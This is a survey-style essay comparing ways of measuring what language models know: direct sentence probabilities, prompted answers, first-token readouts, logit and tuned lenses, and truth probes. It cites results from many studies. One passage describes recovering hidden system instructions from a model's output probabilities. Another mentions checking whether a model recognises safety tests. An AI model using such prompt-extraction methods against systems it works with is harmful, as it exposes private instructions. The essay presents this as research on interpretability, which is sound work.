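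In one prompt, Song, Hu and Mahowald asked a model which sentence it was more likely to produce. They found no sign of introspection, meaning an ability to predict one's own outputs. A large model may therefore answer questions about grammar correctly without drawing on the probabilities it uses to generate text. Pasternak points out that this conclusion rests on a null result.

Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 35 billion parameters, on which word in a sentence should be stressed. For example, the natural answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". The test had 282 such pairs, each with eight ways of marking stress, such as capitals, bold and italics. The direct method did better than chance in every model, and better than asking questions in the smaller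 ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which of two sentences was better worked best by a wide margin. The top score was 95.3%.

Pasternak attributes this to models rarely emphasising a word without some prompting, which lowers the probability of such sentences and makes the direct comparison noisier. To test this, Pasternak marked the stressed words with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more for the direct method than for the choice between two sentences. Out of 34 combinations of model and question, the question did significantly better than the direct method in 5 with ordinary markers and in 12 with random ones. So a low probability may only show that the model wouldn't write that kind of sentence. A question puts the sentence in the input, where it doesn't matter how likely the model is to write it.

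In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) compared the methods on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences. For the question, they labelled the sentences A and B, asked which one followed the standard norms, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten of the 19 models favoured the same letter on more than 95% of pairs, whichever sentence it stood for. Choosing letters at random would pick the same sentence both times on about half the pairs, and only four models, all instruction-tuned, did so on more than 60%. Three of those four were about equally accurate with either method, and the fourth was slightly more accurate with the direct method.

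Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the other models' scores on the questions reflect a preference for a position rather than knowledge of grammar. This is right about the replies, but it seems too pessimistic about the probabilities. The scores use the average margin over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one letter, so a model with that preference and no knowledge would be right about half the time. The base version of Lapa, a 12-billion-parameter model adapted to Ukrainian, chose the same sentence in both orders on almost no pairs, yet its average margin favoured the correct sentence on 76% of pairs. Its replies were useless because a large preference for one letter hid a mostly correct ranking.

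### Dice, labels and diagnoses

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for chance events. The revised study covers about 1,300 scenarios and ten post-trained open models, chosen to represent the state of the art in late 2025. Each scenario is written both as a multiple-choice question, such as one about the probability that two dice add up to 7, and as a text that stops just before the outcome, such as "The sum of their faces is equal to". A completion counts as right if the model assigns the highest probability to the most likely outcome.

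With a plain set of coin flips, the models almost always answered the question correctly, and most completions were right too. When the text mentioned an earlier set of flips, the completions became much less accurate, while most models still answered the question well.

The dice results show that an earlier event in the text can change a model's next-token probabilities. The text states that a die is equally likely to land on any face, and ends with "The die lands on face number". Llama 3.3 70B gave the six faces nearly equal probabilities. But when the text described one roll and then a second, the model's probabilities for the second roll were skewed towards repeating the first number or towards avoiding it. The other models showed similar patterns.

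Mondal and colleagues also report a general skew towards the first face or option, even in texts that call the options equally likely. With abstract options labelled by letters, the probability of "A" should have been 0.5 for two options and 0.17 for six. These are three of the ten models:

| Model | "A" of two options | "A" of four | "A" of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
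| Mistral Large | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The meaning of a label can also matter. Mistral Small favored "Left" over "Right" regardless of their order, but with "Heads" and "Tails" it favored whichever came first.

To summarise such errors, Mondal and colleagues use the Chebyshev distance, the largest gap between the model's probability for any one outcome and the true probability:

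$$d(p, q) = \max_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose a model gives the faces of a fair die probabilities of 0.30, 0.26, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11. The Chebyshev distance is the largest gap between these and the fair probability, which is 0.30 − 0.17 = 0.13 for the first face. The total variation distance, which takes all six faces into account, is 0.23. The Chebyshev distance shows a bias towards a single outcome well, but it can look small when there are many outcomes, as the absolute differences did for the calendar dates in Toney-Wails and Wails' test.

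The distances also leave out the unmatched mass, because Mondal and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the valid outcomes to add up to 1. This hardly matters for the dice, where the unmatched mass averaged at most 0.02. But it averaged 0.25 for Mistral Small in the medical scenarios, partly because some of the probability went to putting the diagnosis in bold.

The models completed sentences well when the clues left only one possible outcome. For example, if a text said that a die roll was even and smaller than 3, every model correctly completed it with 2. When the clues left several possible outcomes, the completions often favoured an unlikely one, though the models could usually answer the matching question.

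In one case, Llama 3.3 70B received figures on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff in surgical wards and elsewhere. Weighted by the number of staff in each place, the figures implied that a worker named Sam had about a 15% chance of burnout, 11% of anxiety and 5% of depression. When asked for the probability of anxiety, the model assigned 99.96% probability to the correct option, 11%. But when the text ended with "Sam is most likely to suffer from", it assigned 99.08% probability to "anxiety", even though burnout was more likely.

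### Should the two formats agree?

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, the forerunner of *Express Your Doubts*, object to this kind of comparison using Hu and Levy's own example. Hu and Levy assumed that a model which handled the question perfectly would give "are" and "is" the same probabilities in both formats. Wagner and Abend reply that a gap between the formats isn't a defect, because the model should give the completion distribution after the stem and the response distribution after the question. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. After a question about the likeliest next word, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation, because "are" is then the right answer.

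This is a good objection to comparing the probabilities themselves, but a much weaker one to comparing which answer ranks first, because the most common continuation should rank first in both formats.

The comparison between the two methods is least fair in Hu and Levy's word-prediction task. Suppose people continue the stem with "are" 80% of the time and "were" 20% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies when completing the sentence gets an average log-probability of −0.50. A model that is asked for the most likely word and answers well might put 0.99 on "are" and 0.01 on "were". Its average is −0.93, which is worse even though its answer is correct. The lower scores for questions on this task are therefore very weak evidence that the models failed to understand the question.

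The item-by-item correlations are also hard to interpret. When a model assigns high probability to its answers, the margins between answers may be similar for an easy pair and a very easy pair, while the margins in direct log-probability differ greatly. The correlation would then be low even if both methods picked the same sentence in every pair.

The results from comparing two words or two sentences mostly hold. A model that gives the sentence with "has studied" a higher probability, but picks "have studied" when asked which is better English, has failed to use information it has. The results from judging single sentences are less clear. The direct method only had to rank the good sentence above the bad one. The question required "Yes" to be more probable than "No" for the good sentence and less probable for the bad one, so an offset toward either answer could cause errors even when the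 ranking was right. Pasternak's scoring avoids this by checking only whether "Yes" has a higher margin over "No" for the good sentence than for the bad one. Yes-or-no questions still did worst under that scoring, so an offset is probably not the whole explanation.

The same distinction applies to the results of Mondal and colleagues. A skewed distribution after "The die lands on face number" is poor evidence that a model believes the die is loaded. Any guess about a fair die is as good as any other, and writers who describe two rolls may avoid repeating a number because it would look odd. But the objection doesn't justify the model's diagnosis. "Most likely" calls for a best guess, so it is reasonable for the model to give one answer a probability near 1, but that answer should be "burnout".

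Even in that comparison, the difference in accuracy could partly reflect the difficulty of the sums, as well as the format. The multiple-choice question required one weighted average, and the right figure was among the options. To complete the sentence, the model had to calculate three weighted averages and compare them before producing the next token. Mondal and colleagues' set-up also allowed the model to reason before answering a multiple-choice question.

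Sometimes the two methods should produce different rankings. Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone by name, so "Oleh, come in" should begin with "Olezhe". Across Babarytskyi and colleagues' 19 models, the direct method favoured the correct form in only 15% of pairs, partly because the correct forms are slightly longer on average. The models also gave higher probability to several expressions that handbooks reject but Ukrainians commonly use. An instruction-tuned version of Lapa gave the correct form of address the higher probability in 58% of pairs. When asked which sentence met the standard, however, its average margins were right on 98.6% of all the pairs in the test, so it was wrong on at most 20 of the 300 about forms of address. The sentence probabilities seem to reflect usage, while the answers seem to reflect the rule, and a model could have accurate information about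 both.

### First tokens and written answers

For most of the "answers" in these comparisons, the researchers compared the probabilities of a few possible answer tokens, such as A and B, instead of letting the model write a reply. This can give the wrong result. In an invented example, a model's first token is "Sure" with probability 0.7, "B" with 0.2 and "A" with 0.1. After "Sure", it chooses A nine times out of ten. Comparing the probabilities of the two letters gives B, but the model will choose A in 73% of its written replies.

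Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. They gave six Llama 2 and Mistral chat models multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options of each question ten times. They took the option letter with the highest first-token probability, let the model write a full reply, and used a trained classifier to work out which option the reply chose. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 9% to 51% of questions:

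| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy of written reply | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Two methods can be similarly accurate and still disagree on many questions. Mistral 7B's scores under the two methods differ by less than one point, but the methods gave different answers to about one question in seven. This disagreement matters to a researcher who wants to know what the model believes about a particular question, though someone studying average performance could ignore it.

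The mismatch was larger on 414 survey questions about public issues, at 66% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals were a major cause. The smallest model declined to answer about half the time, even though its first-token probabilities could still favour one of the opinions. Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but didn't remove it.

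Showing the models an example of the answer format could bias the first-token method toward the example's answer. When Wang and colleagues included a dummy question that ended with "Answer: C", the method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% with a strict instruction and no example. The written replies to the prompt with the example were spread more evenly, so the first-token method had mostly measured copying from the prompt.

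In five of the six models, written replies also changed less than first-token answers when the order of the options changed. Some of that stability may come from refusals, since a model that refuses every version of a question is consistent. The follow-up study *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written replies more robust to changes in the prompt, except in one Mistral model whose first tokens matched its replies. For that model, the two methods were about equally robust.

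These models are all old, and the size of the mismatch may not carry over to current ones. In Dong and colleagues' 2026 test of opposing statements, the two letters held nearly all the probability in seven of eight models, so openings like "Sure" can't have been much of a problem. But this doesn't show that the most probable letter matches what the model would write in a full reply. Researchers can also supply the opening of the reply. Pasternak did this in one of two versions of each question, using "My answer is" so that the letter had to come next. This prevents pleasantries but also makes it harder for the model to refuse or qualify its answer. The safest check is to generate full replies for a sample of the questions and report how often they agree with the letters.

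### Stated confidence and repeated sampling

A model can express a degree of confidence in its reply, which is different from the probability that it gives that reply. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with the question "When was Mark Bils born?" One model replies with a date, and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Yona and colleagues (2024) compared how decisive such replies sounded with how likely the model was to give them, and concluded that models convey their uncertainty poorly. Wagner and Abend think this doesn't follow, because a model that always gives its best guess could name the same date every time and accurately put its chance of being right at 30%.

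Stated confidence is at least an answer to the question the researcher wants to ask. But the model has to produce it like any other text, and can do so badly. Written probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a model could put "mammal" at 90% and "fish" at 20%, whereas the candidates' shares of a readout always add up to 1. Complicated distributions are also hard to put into words. Tian and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported conflicting results on calibration, so neither written confidence nor token probabilities can serve as the standard for the other. Agreement would be reassuring, but a difference doesn't show that the model is misreporting a belief.

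In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the same question many times and counts how many replies choose each candidate. For a single next token, this only approximates the readout. For full replies, it can estimate the probability that the model ends up choosing "mammal", which a readout can't easily give. The exact probability is a sum over every possible text that makes that choice, whatever its opening, wording or afterthought. No researcher can list all these texts, but sampling draws them in proportion to their probabilities. In the invented "Sure" example, 100 replies would give about 73 votes for A, with a standard error of around 4. The count still measures how often the model gives an answer, so Wagner and Abend's objection to treating this as a degree of belief also applies.

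Suppose a model gives "mammal" a probability of 0.6 as the next word after "A whale is a kind of", answers "mammal" in 99 of 100 samples when asked what kind of animal a whale is, and reports 95% confidence in that answer. These numbers are compatible because they measure different things: how the sentence usually continues, which answer the model gives, and how likely it rates that answer to be right. The model's answers would conflict with its stated confidence if, for example, nearly all the sampled answers were "fish" but the model rated "mammal" as far more likely to be right.

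### What behaviour can show

A token's probability can't distinguish between interpretations that share that token. If a sentence mentions John and Bill and the next one begins with "he", the probability of "he" doesn't show which man the model takes it to mean. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) makes this point and concludes that a question is necessary in such cases.

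Behavioural tests can also follow a piece of information over many steps. A readout after the whale stem covers one position in one text, so it can't show whether the model would use the fact later, for instance by allowing for trips to the surface when planning how to track a whale. In Mondal and colleagues' medical case, Llama first wrote that Sam was most likely to suffer from anxiety. It then worked through the statistics and correctly arrived at 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still stated that anxiety had the highest rate. The readout had suggested that the model couldn't combine the figures. The text after the measured token shows that it could, but that it kept to its first answer after its own sums had contradicted it.

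A readout can also show things that a reply doesn't. The reply "anxiety" doesn't show that burnout and depression together had less than 1% of the probability. A model that always answers "A" may seem ignorant, but comparing its margins with the options in both orders can reveal some knowledge. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written replies scored zero, but its first-token probabilities still ranked the options. Those rankings could reflect knowledge of the subject or just a preference for certain letters, and we can't determine which from the refusals.

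## How much of the model's internal state reaches the output

A refusal can hide a model's ranking of the options, and a pair of probabilities can hide most of what the model computed. Suppose a model's final hidden state has only two numbers, and the model has to answer whether a picture contains a sphere. The hidden state is (1, 3) for one picture and (1, −3) for another. The margin of "yes" over "no" is the hidden state multiplied by the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix:

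$$m = h \cdot (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})$$

If that difference is (1, 0), the margin is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 for one picture and 1 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 1 for the other. The second number in the hidden state might encode whether the sphere is metal, but the margin multiplies it by zero. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and a margin still measures only one direction. The hidden state can change in any direction at right angles to that one without affecting the margin.

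A third token can bring the missing number back. Let the rows be (0.5, 0) for "yes", (−0.5, 0) for "no" and (−4, 0.5) for "metal":

| Hidden state | Margin | "yes" | "no" | "metal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| (1, −3) | 1 | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.002 |

"Yes" leads comfortably both times, but "metal" is about 19 times as probable for the first picture.

### What the full list of logits preserves

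The next-token probabilities for the whole vocabulary preserve nearly all of the final hidden state. Each token's logit gives one equation, and there are far more tokens in the vocabulary than unknowns in the hidden state. Nazir and colleagues prove that subtracting one reference token's log-probability from each of the others gives weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 of these differences are normally enough to solve for the whole hidden state. Someone who doesn't know the output matrix still gets all of it, but in unfamiliar coordinates. The method can fail if some of the chosen tokens have nearly redundant rows in the output matrix, so the researchers picked tokens at random and took 100 more than they needed.

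Researchers have used next-token probabilities to reconstruct prompts they couldn't see. From the probabilities at a single position, a trained model recovered the exact wording of 24% of the instructions given to Llama 2 Chat. A version that read 64 positions recovered 51%. So one next-token distribution can contain enough information to recover an entire instruction, and later positions add more.

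The output step loses some information. Just before the multiplication, the model divides the hidden state by its scale, so (1, 3) and (2, 6) would produce the same logits. Some directions in the hidden state also have almost no direct effect on any logit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports about a dozen such directions out of 768 in GPT-2, and reports that certain neurons write almost exclusively to them. These neurons can still affect the probabilities indirectly, because extra length in one of these directions increases the scale that the model divides by, which shrinks everything else and brings the logits closer together.

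A direction can also have little effect on the logits overall but a large effect on the answer. After "She poured the milk into the", "cup" and "glass" may be nearly tied, so a slight change in the difference between their logits decides which one leads. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives this example and tests ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu took the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least and replaced the final hidden state's components along them with their averages. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. Those directions carried a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. Measuring the overall distance between two lists of logits could therefore miss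 the difference between "mammal" and "fish".

### What a yes-or-no question leaves in the logits

In *What do your logits know?*, a 2026 study done at Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues tested how much information a researcher loses by reading only a few logits. They showed computer-generated scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders to three models that accept images (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B), and asked for a one-word answer to questions such as whether the image contained a yellow sphere. They also added noise or blur to the images, which tended to flip the answer from "yes" to "no".

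The researchers then trained linear probes to predict facts about each image, either from the hidden states or from the logits for the first word of the answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes did this well:

| What the probe reads | Noise level (error) | Object's colour | Object's size | Number of other objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 1.00 | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.78 | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
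| All spellings of "yes" and "no" | 0.10 | 36% | 65% | 1.67 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 0.08 | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many logits | 0.02 | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.01 | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", mainly carried information about the noise that altered the answer, and even that information was limited. The probes' error of 0.78 in predicting noise from these logits was only modestly better than guessing, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the accuracy as high. The probes also had to identify which of three kinds of noise an image had. Using the two logits, they were right 37% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33% by chance.

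Including other spellings, such as "YES", cut the error for the noise level from 0.78 to 0.10. Adding up the spellings' probabilities is still the right way to score the answer "yes", but it discards differences between them that vary with image quality.

Longer lists of logits also revealed properties that the question didn't mention. The researchers separated the attributes mentioned in the question from the others, because a probe could have picked up the colour from a question about a yellow sphere. The probes predicted the unmentioned attributes well, though less accurately than the mentioned ones. In a second test, the probes had to predict whether an ordinary photograph contained a person when the question was about something else. The top two logits gave 50% accuracy in all three models, the same as guessing. Several hundred logits gave 90% to 92%, and hidden states gave 93% to 94%.

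Many commercial services show at most the top 20 log-probabilities. When Fedzechkina and colleagues imposed that limit, the best probe for Qwen still got the object's colour right 48% of the time. Its score for detecting a person was 58%, little better than chance.

Information can therefore be present in the logits without being part of the answer. If the probability of "metal" rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, a probe can make use of the difference, but the model will still answer "yes". The probe also learns from labelled images, which supply the rule for turning a pattern of logits into "metal" or "large". So if a researcher trained a probe on 500 logits after the whale stem and it could tell mammals from fish, this wouldn't show that the model uses the distinction to complete the sentence. (Whether probes find more knowledge than the logits do is a separate question.)

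### Reading earlier layers

In the Apple study, probes on the last layer usually did about as well as probes on the best one, so most of the loss came from reading two logits instead of many. But the last layer doesn't show how the prediction formed. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed a way to see this in *interpreting GPT* (2020), which is to apply the output step to an earlier layer as if it were the last. This is the logit lens. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, the lens normalises it and multiplies it by the output matrix:

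$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Applying the model's final output step to the vector from an earlier layer often produces sensible words, though this is not guaranteed. It often works because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so the numbers in the vector tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next.

In GPT-2, the early layers sometimes gave nonsense, the middle layers gave plausible guesses, and the later ones refined them. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens at first gave "oreceptor" (for "autoreceptor") and later "oregressive". When a text contained "when people say plasma" and then repeated "when people say", "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers. The post cautions that hidden states probably contain other information that can't be understood as scores for tokens.

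The logit lens works poorly on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the token the model had last read. The lens can also favour certain tokens whatever the text. To measure this, they averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the averages with the final layer's. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the gap was about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

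It's therefore risky to read the sequence of guesses as a belief changing in response to evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because the agent should already have accounted for the predictable part. If the lens always gives "mammal" too low a probability in the middle layers, a rise towards the end is predictable and doesn't show that the model is responding to evidence about whales.

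Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, first translates the hidden state into the form that the output step expects:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Researchers fit them on ordinary text so that the lens matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The fitting uses no true-or-false labels, so the lens can't learn the right answers from labels as a probe can. The lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token far better.

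Earlier layers add information to a two-token readout. Fedzechkina and colleagues used a tuned lens to follow "yes" and "no" through every layer of Qwen. A linear probe on those scores predicted the object's colour correctly 62% of the time, compared with 14% using only the final-layer logits for the two tokens. But a probe on the same number of final-layer logits was correct 85% of the time, so for properties of the object in the question, reading more tokens from the last layer would have been at least as informative.

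Researchers fit the tuned lens to predict the model's output, so it can give the final answer at a layer where the model is still working on something else. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) call this weakness "skipping ahead" and propose the Jacobian lens as an alternative. They measure how a small change to a hidden state would change the final-layer hidden states at the same position and later ones, average this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix $J_\ell$, and apply that matrix to the hidden state before the output step. The lens then lists the words that the hidden state tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later.

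On a prompt that required first working out "Mars", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. In another test, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "nine" and then "seven" in the middle layers, then the rest of the word in later layers. The next token in the copied sentence gave no sign of the arithmetic, so the next-token probabilities at that position would have accurately measured what came next without providing evidence of whether the model could do the sum.

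Lenses also have limits. They all end with the output matrix, so they hardly register the directions that it barely amplifies. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues tested what those directions do in the middle layers. When they gave Qwen3-8B passages containing a false statement, it preferred the passage's answer to the true one 88% of the time. This fell to 22% when they shuffled the weakly amplified part of the hidden states between positions in four layers, but only to 81% after a comparable shuffle of other directions. Accuracy on factual questions without a passage fell by at most two percentage points. The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the preference for the passage fell from 83% to 65%. At least in Qwen, then, the model's use of what it has just read depends heavily on directions that a logit lens barely detects.

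Finding information with a lens doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that the parts of the model where a behaviour is easiest to see aren't necessarily the parts where a change affects that behaviour most.

### Different lenses, different words

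The text used to fit a lens can change the result. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom. They read the same hidden state, at layer 26, with two Jacobian lenses, one fitted on English text and the other on Chinese. The English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London.

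They repeated the comparison at four layers of each model, with 90 prompts for English and German and 80 for the other pairs. These are the ranges across the layers, using 100 fitting texts per lens:

| Model | Lenses compared | Different top token |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 64–100% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two English | 1–8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two Chinese | 2–10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 51–80% |
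| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 29–80% |

Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language had low disagreement rates, so the language mattered far more than the particular sample. Tripling the amount of text for the Qwen lenses made little difference. The English and Chinese versions of a simpler relative of the tuned lens also disagreed, on 24% to 94% of prompts.

These results weaken an inference Gurnee and colleagues drew after finding English words in Claude's middle layers while it processed a Chinese prompt. They took the words as evidence that the intermediate computation happens in English. But for 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, He and colleagues got mostly Latin script from the English lens and mostly Chinese script from the Chinese one. The language of the words can come from the lens, so it doesn't show which language the model works in, if it works in any.

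The disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses may matter less for measuring beliefs than you would think from the rates. "London" and "伦敦" are the same answer, so a researcher who counts them as one candidate would find no conflict. He et al. looked for this overlap by breaking the rows of the output matrix into shared components. When the two lenses gave different top tokens, the same component contributed most to both scores in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. In the other cases, the difference could be more than translation.

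The final-layer readout and the plain logit lens avoid this problem because neither has a lens to fit. With a fitted lens, a researcher can check a result such as "mammal" over "fish" by fitting a second lens on different text and comparing the margins. It isn't yet clear how much the subject of the fitting text matters when the language stays the same. He and colleagues suggest testing this by varying how often the fitting text discusses oversight of AI and checking whether the signs that a model recognises a safety test change.

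## Does the model know more than its output probabilities show?

Unlike a lens, a truth probe usually needs statements labelled true or false, and it looks for a difference between the hidden states of the two groups. Probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers, and many researchers have concluded that models know more than they express. This may be right for some facts, but in one carefully controlled test, most of the information that seemed hidden was already in the logits, and subtracting one number from the margin recovered it.

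### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that separates true statements about animals from false ones. The researcher runs statements such as "Whales are mammals" and "Salmon are mammals" through the model and saves the hidden state for the last token at a chosen layer. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

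$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the score is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject or with a different structure, because a probe trained and tested on sentences about whales may only have learned which words go with "whale".

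The margin is the same kind of weighted sum as a probe, using weights from the output matrix at the last layer. A probe at that layer could learn the same weights. With enough training data, it should do about as well as the margin even if the model knows nothing beyond what its output probabilities show, so only a probe that clearly outperforms the margin needs explaining.

A probe can outperform the model's output probabilities by learning the task from its training labels, as the optimised stems did on a BERT with random parameters. For example, if the true statements in the training set happen to be shorter than the false ones, the probe can score well by detecting length.

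Even if the information is in the hidden state, the model may not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to forecasting share prices by consulting an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own predictions. To show that a model uses what a probe finds, a researcher would have to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and check that the model's answers change to match.

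### Early probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also showed that the early probes could fail badly. They followed a method Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier in 2023, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained probes on Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model with statements about all the subjects but one, then tested them on the one left out. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts and 72% to 77% of statements about companies.

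They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41% on the facts and 43–56% on the companies, compared with about 50% for guessing. BERT had similar trouble with "A robin is not a". A probe that ignored "not" would have scored around 18% on the facts, so the word did affect these probes' answers, but they still got most of the negated facts wrong. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

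Many properties would fit the original training labels as well as truth does. A probe could be detecting sentences that are true and contain no negation, or true and easy to check online, or widely believed. A more varied training set would rule out some of these possibilities. But researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, so the training set will always favour facts that people can check.

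In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, a way to train a probe without labeling statements as true or false. It trains the probe to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1 and are not both near 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on simple statements, the probes met the requirement almost perfectly, mostly by detecting which sentence contained the negation, and were 50% to 57% accurate. Better training would not solve the problem, because a probe could still track something other than truth, such as whether a statement is "true and commonly believed". The probabilities that it is and that it isn't also add up to 1.

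Negation has since become less of an obstacle. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained only on simple statements worked well on logical transformations of them, although it leaves open whether models use what the probes detect. However, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and didn't transfer reliably from one task to another.

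Easy test statements can also make a probe look better than it is. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results, but pointed out that some of the false statements were absurd, such as one about flying zebras. The probes did worse on 245 sentences that the OPT model had written itself. At the last layer, the AUC was 0.77 but accuracy was only 64%. Moving the probe's cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.89 raised accuracy to 73%, so probes can have offsets too.

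True statements are usually more probable than false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that many probes missed false statements when a model was playing a character who gets facts wrong, and suggested that the probes may have been tracking how probable a statement was. If so, they were only reading the output probabilities indirectly, and their results would not show that the model knows more than those probabilities show.

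### Ranking the right answer first

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, improved on earlier probes by reading the hidden state at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, their probe separated right from wrong replies with an AUC of 0.85 for a Mistral chat model, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's logits. For a Llama 3 chat model, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79. However, probes trained on one dataset rarely beat the logits when tested on another.

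A probe can get a high AUC over many questions by recognising which questions are hard, without any information about which answer is right. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 replies to each question and used the probe to pick one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. The gains were largest on questions where the model had shown no preference for the right answer, reaching 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups.

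A follow-up by some of the same researchers made this comparison the definition of knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, take every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question, and count how often a given score ranks the right one higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in R}\,\sum_{b \in W}\mathbf{1}[s(a) > s(b)]$$

Here $R$ is the set of right answers, $W$ is the set of wrong ones, and the bracketed expression is 1 when true and 0 otherwise. $K$ is much like an AUC for a single question. The full definition of $K$ also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording. By this measure, a model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its hidden states gets a higher average $K$ than every score that uses only its output probabilities.

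The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions each, on who a person married, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician and which company makes a product. For every question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it, so all the wrong answers came from the model. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were right.

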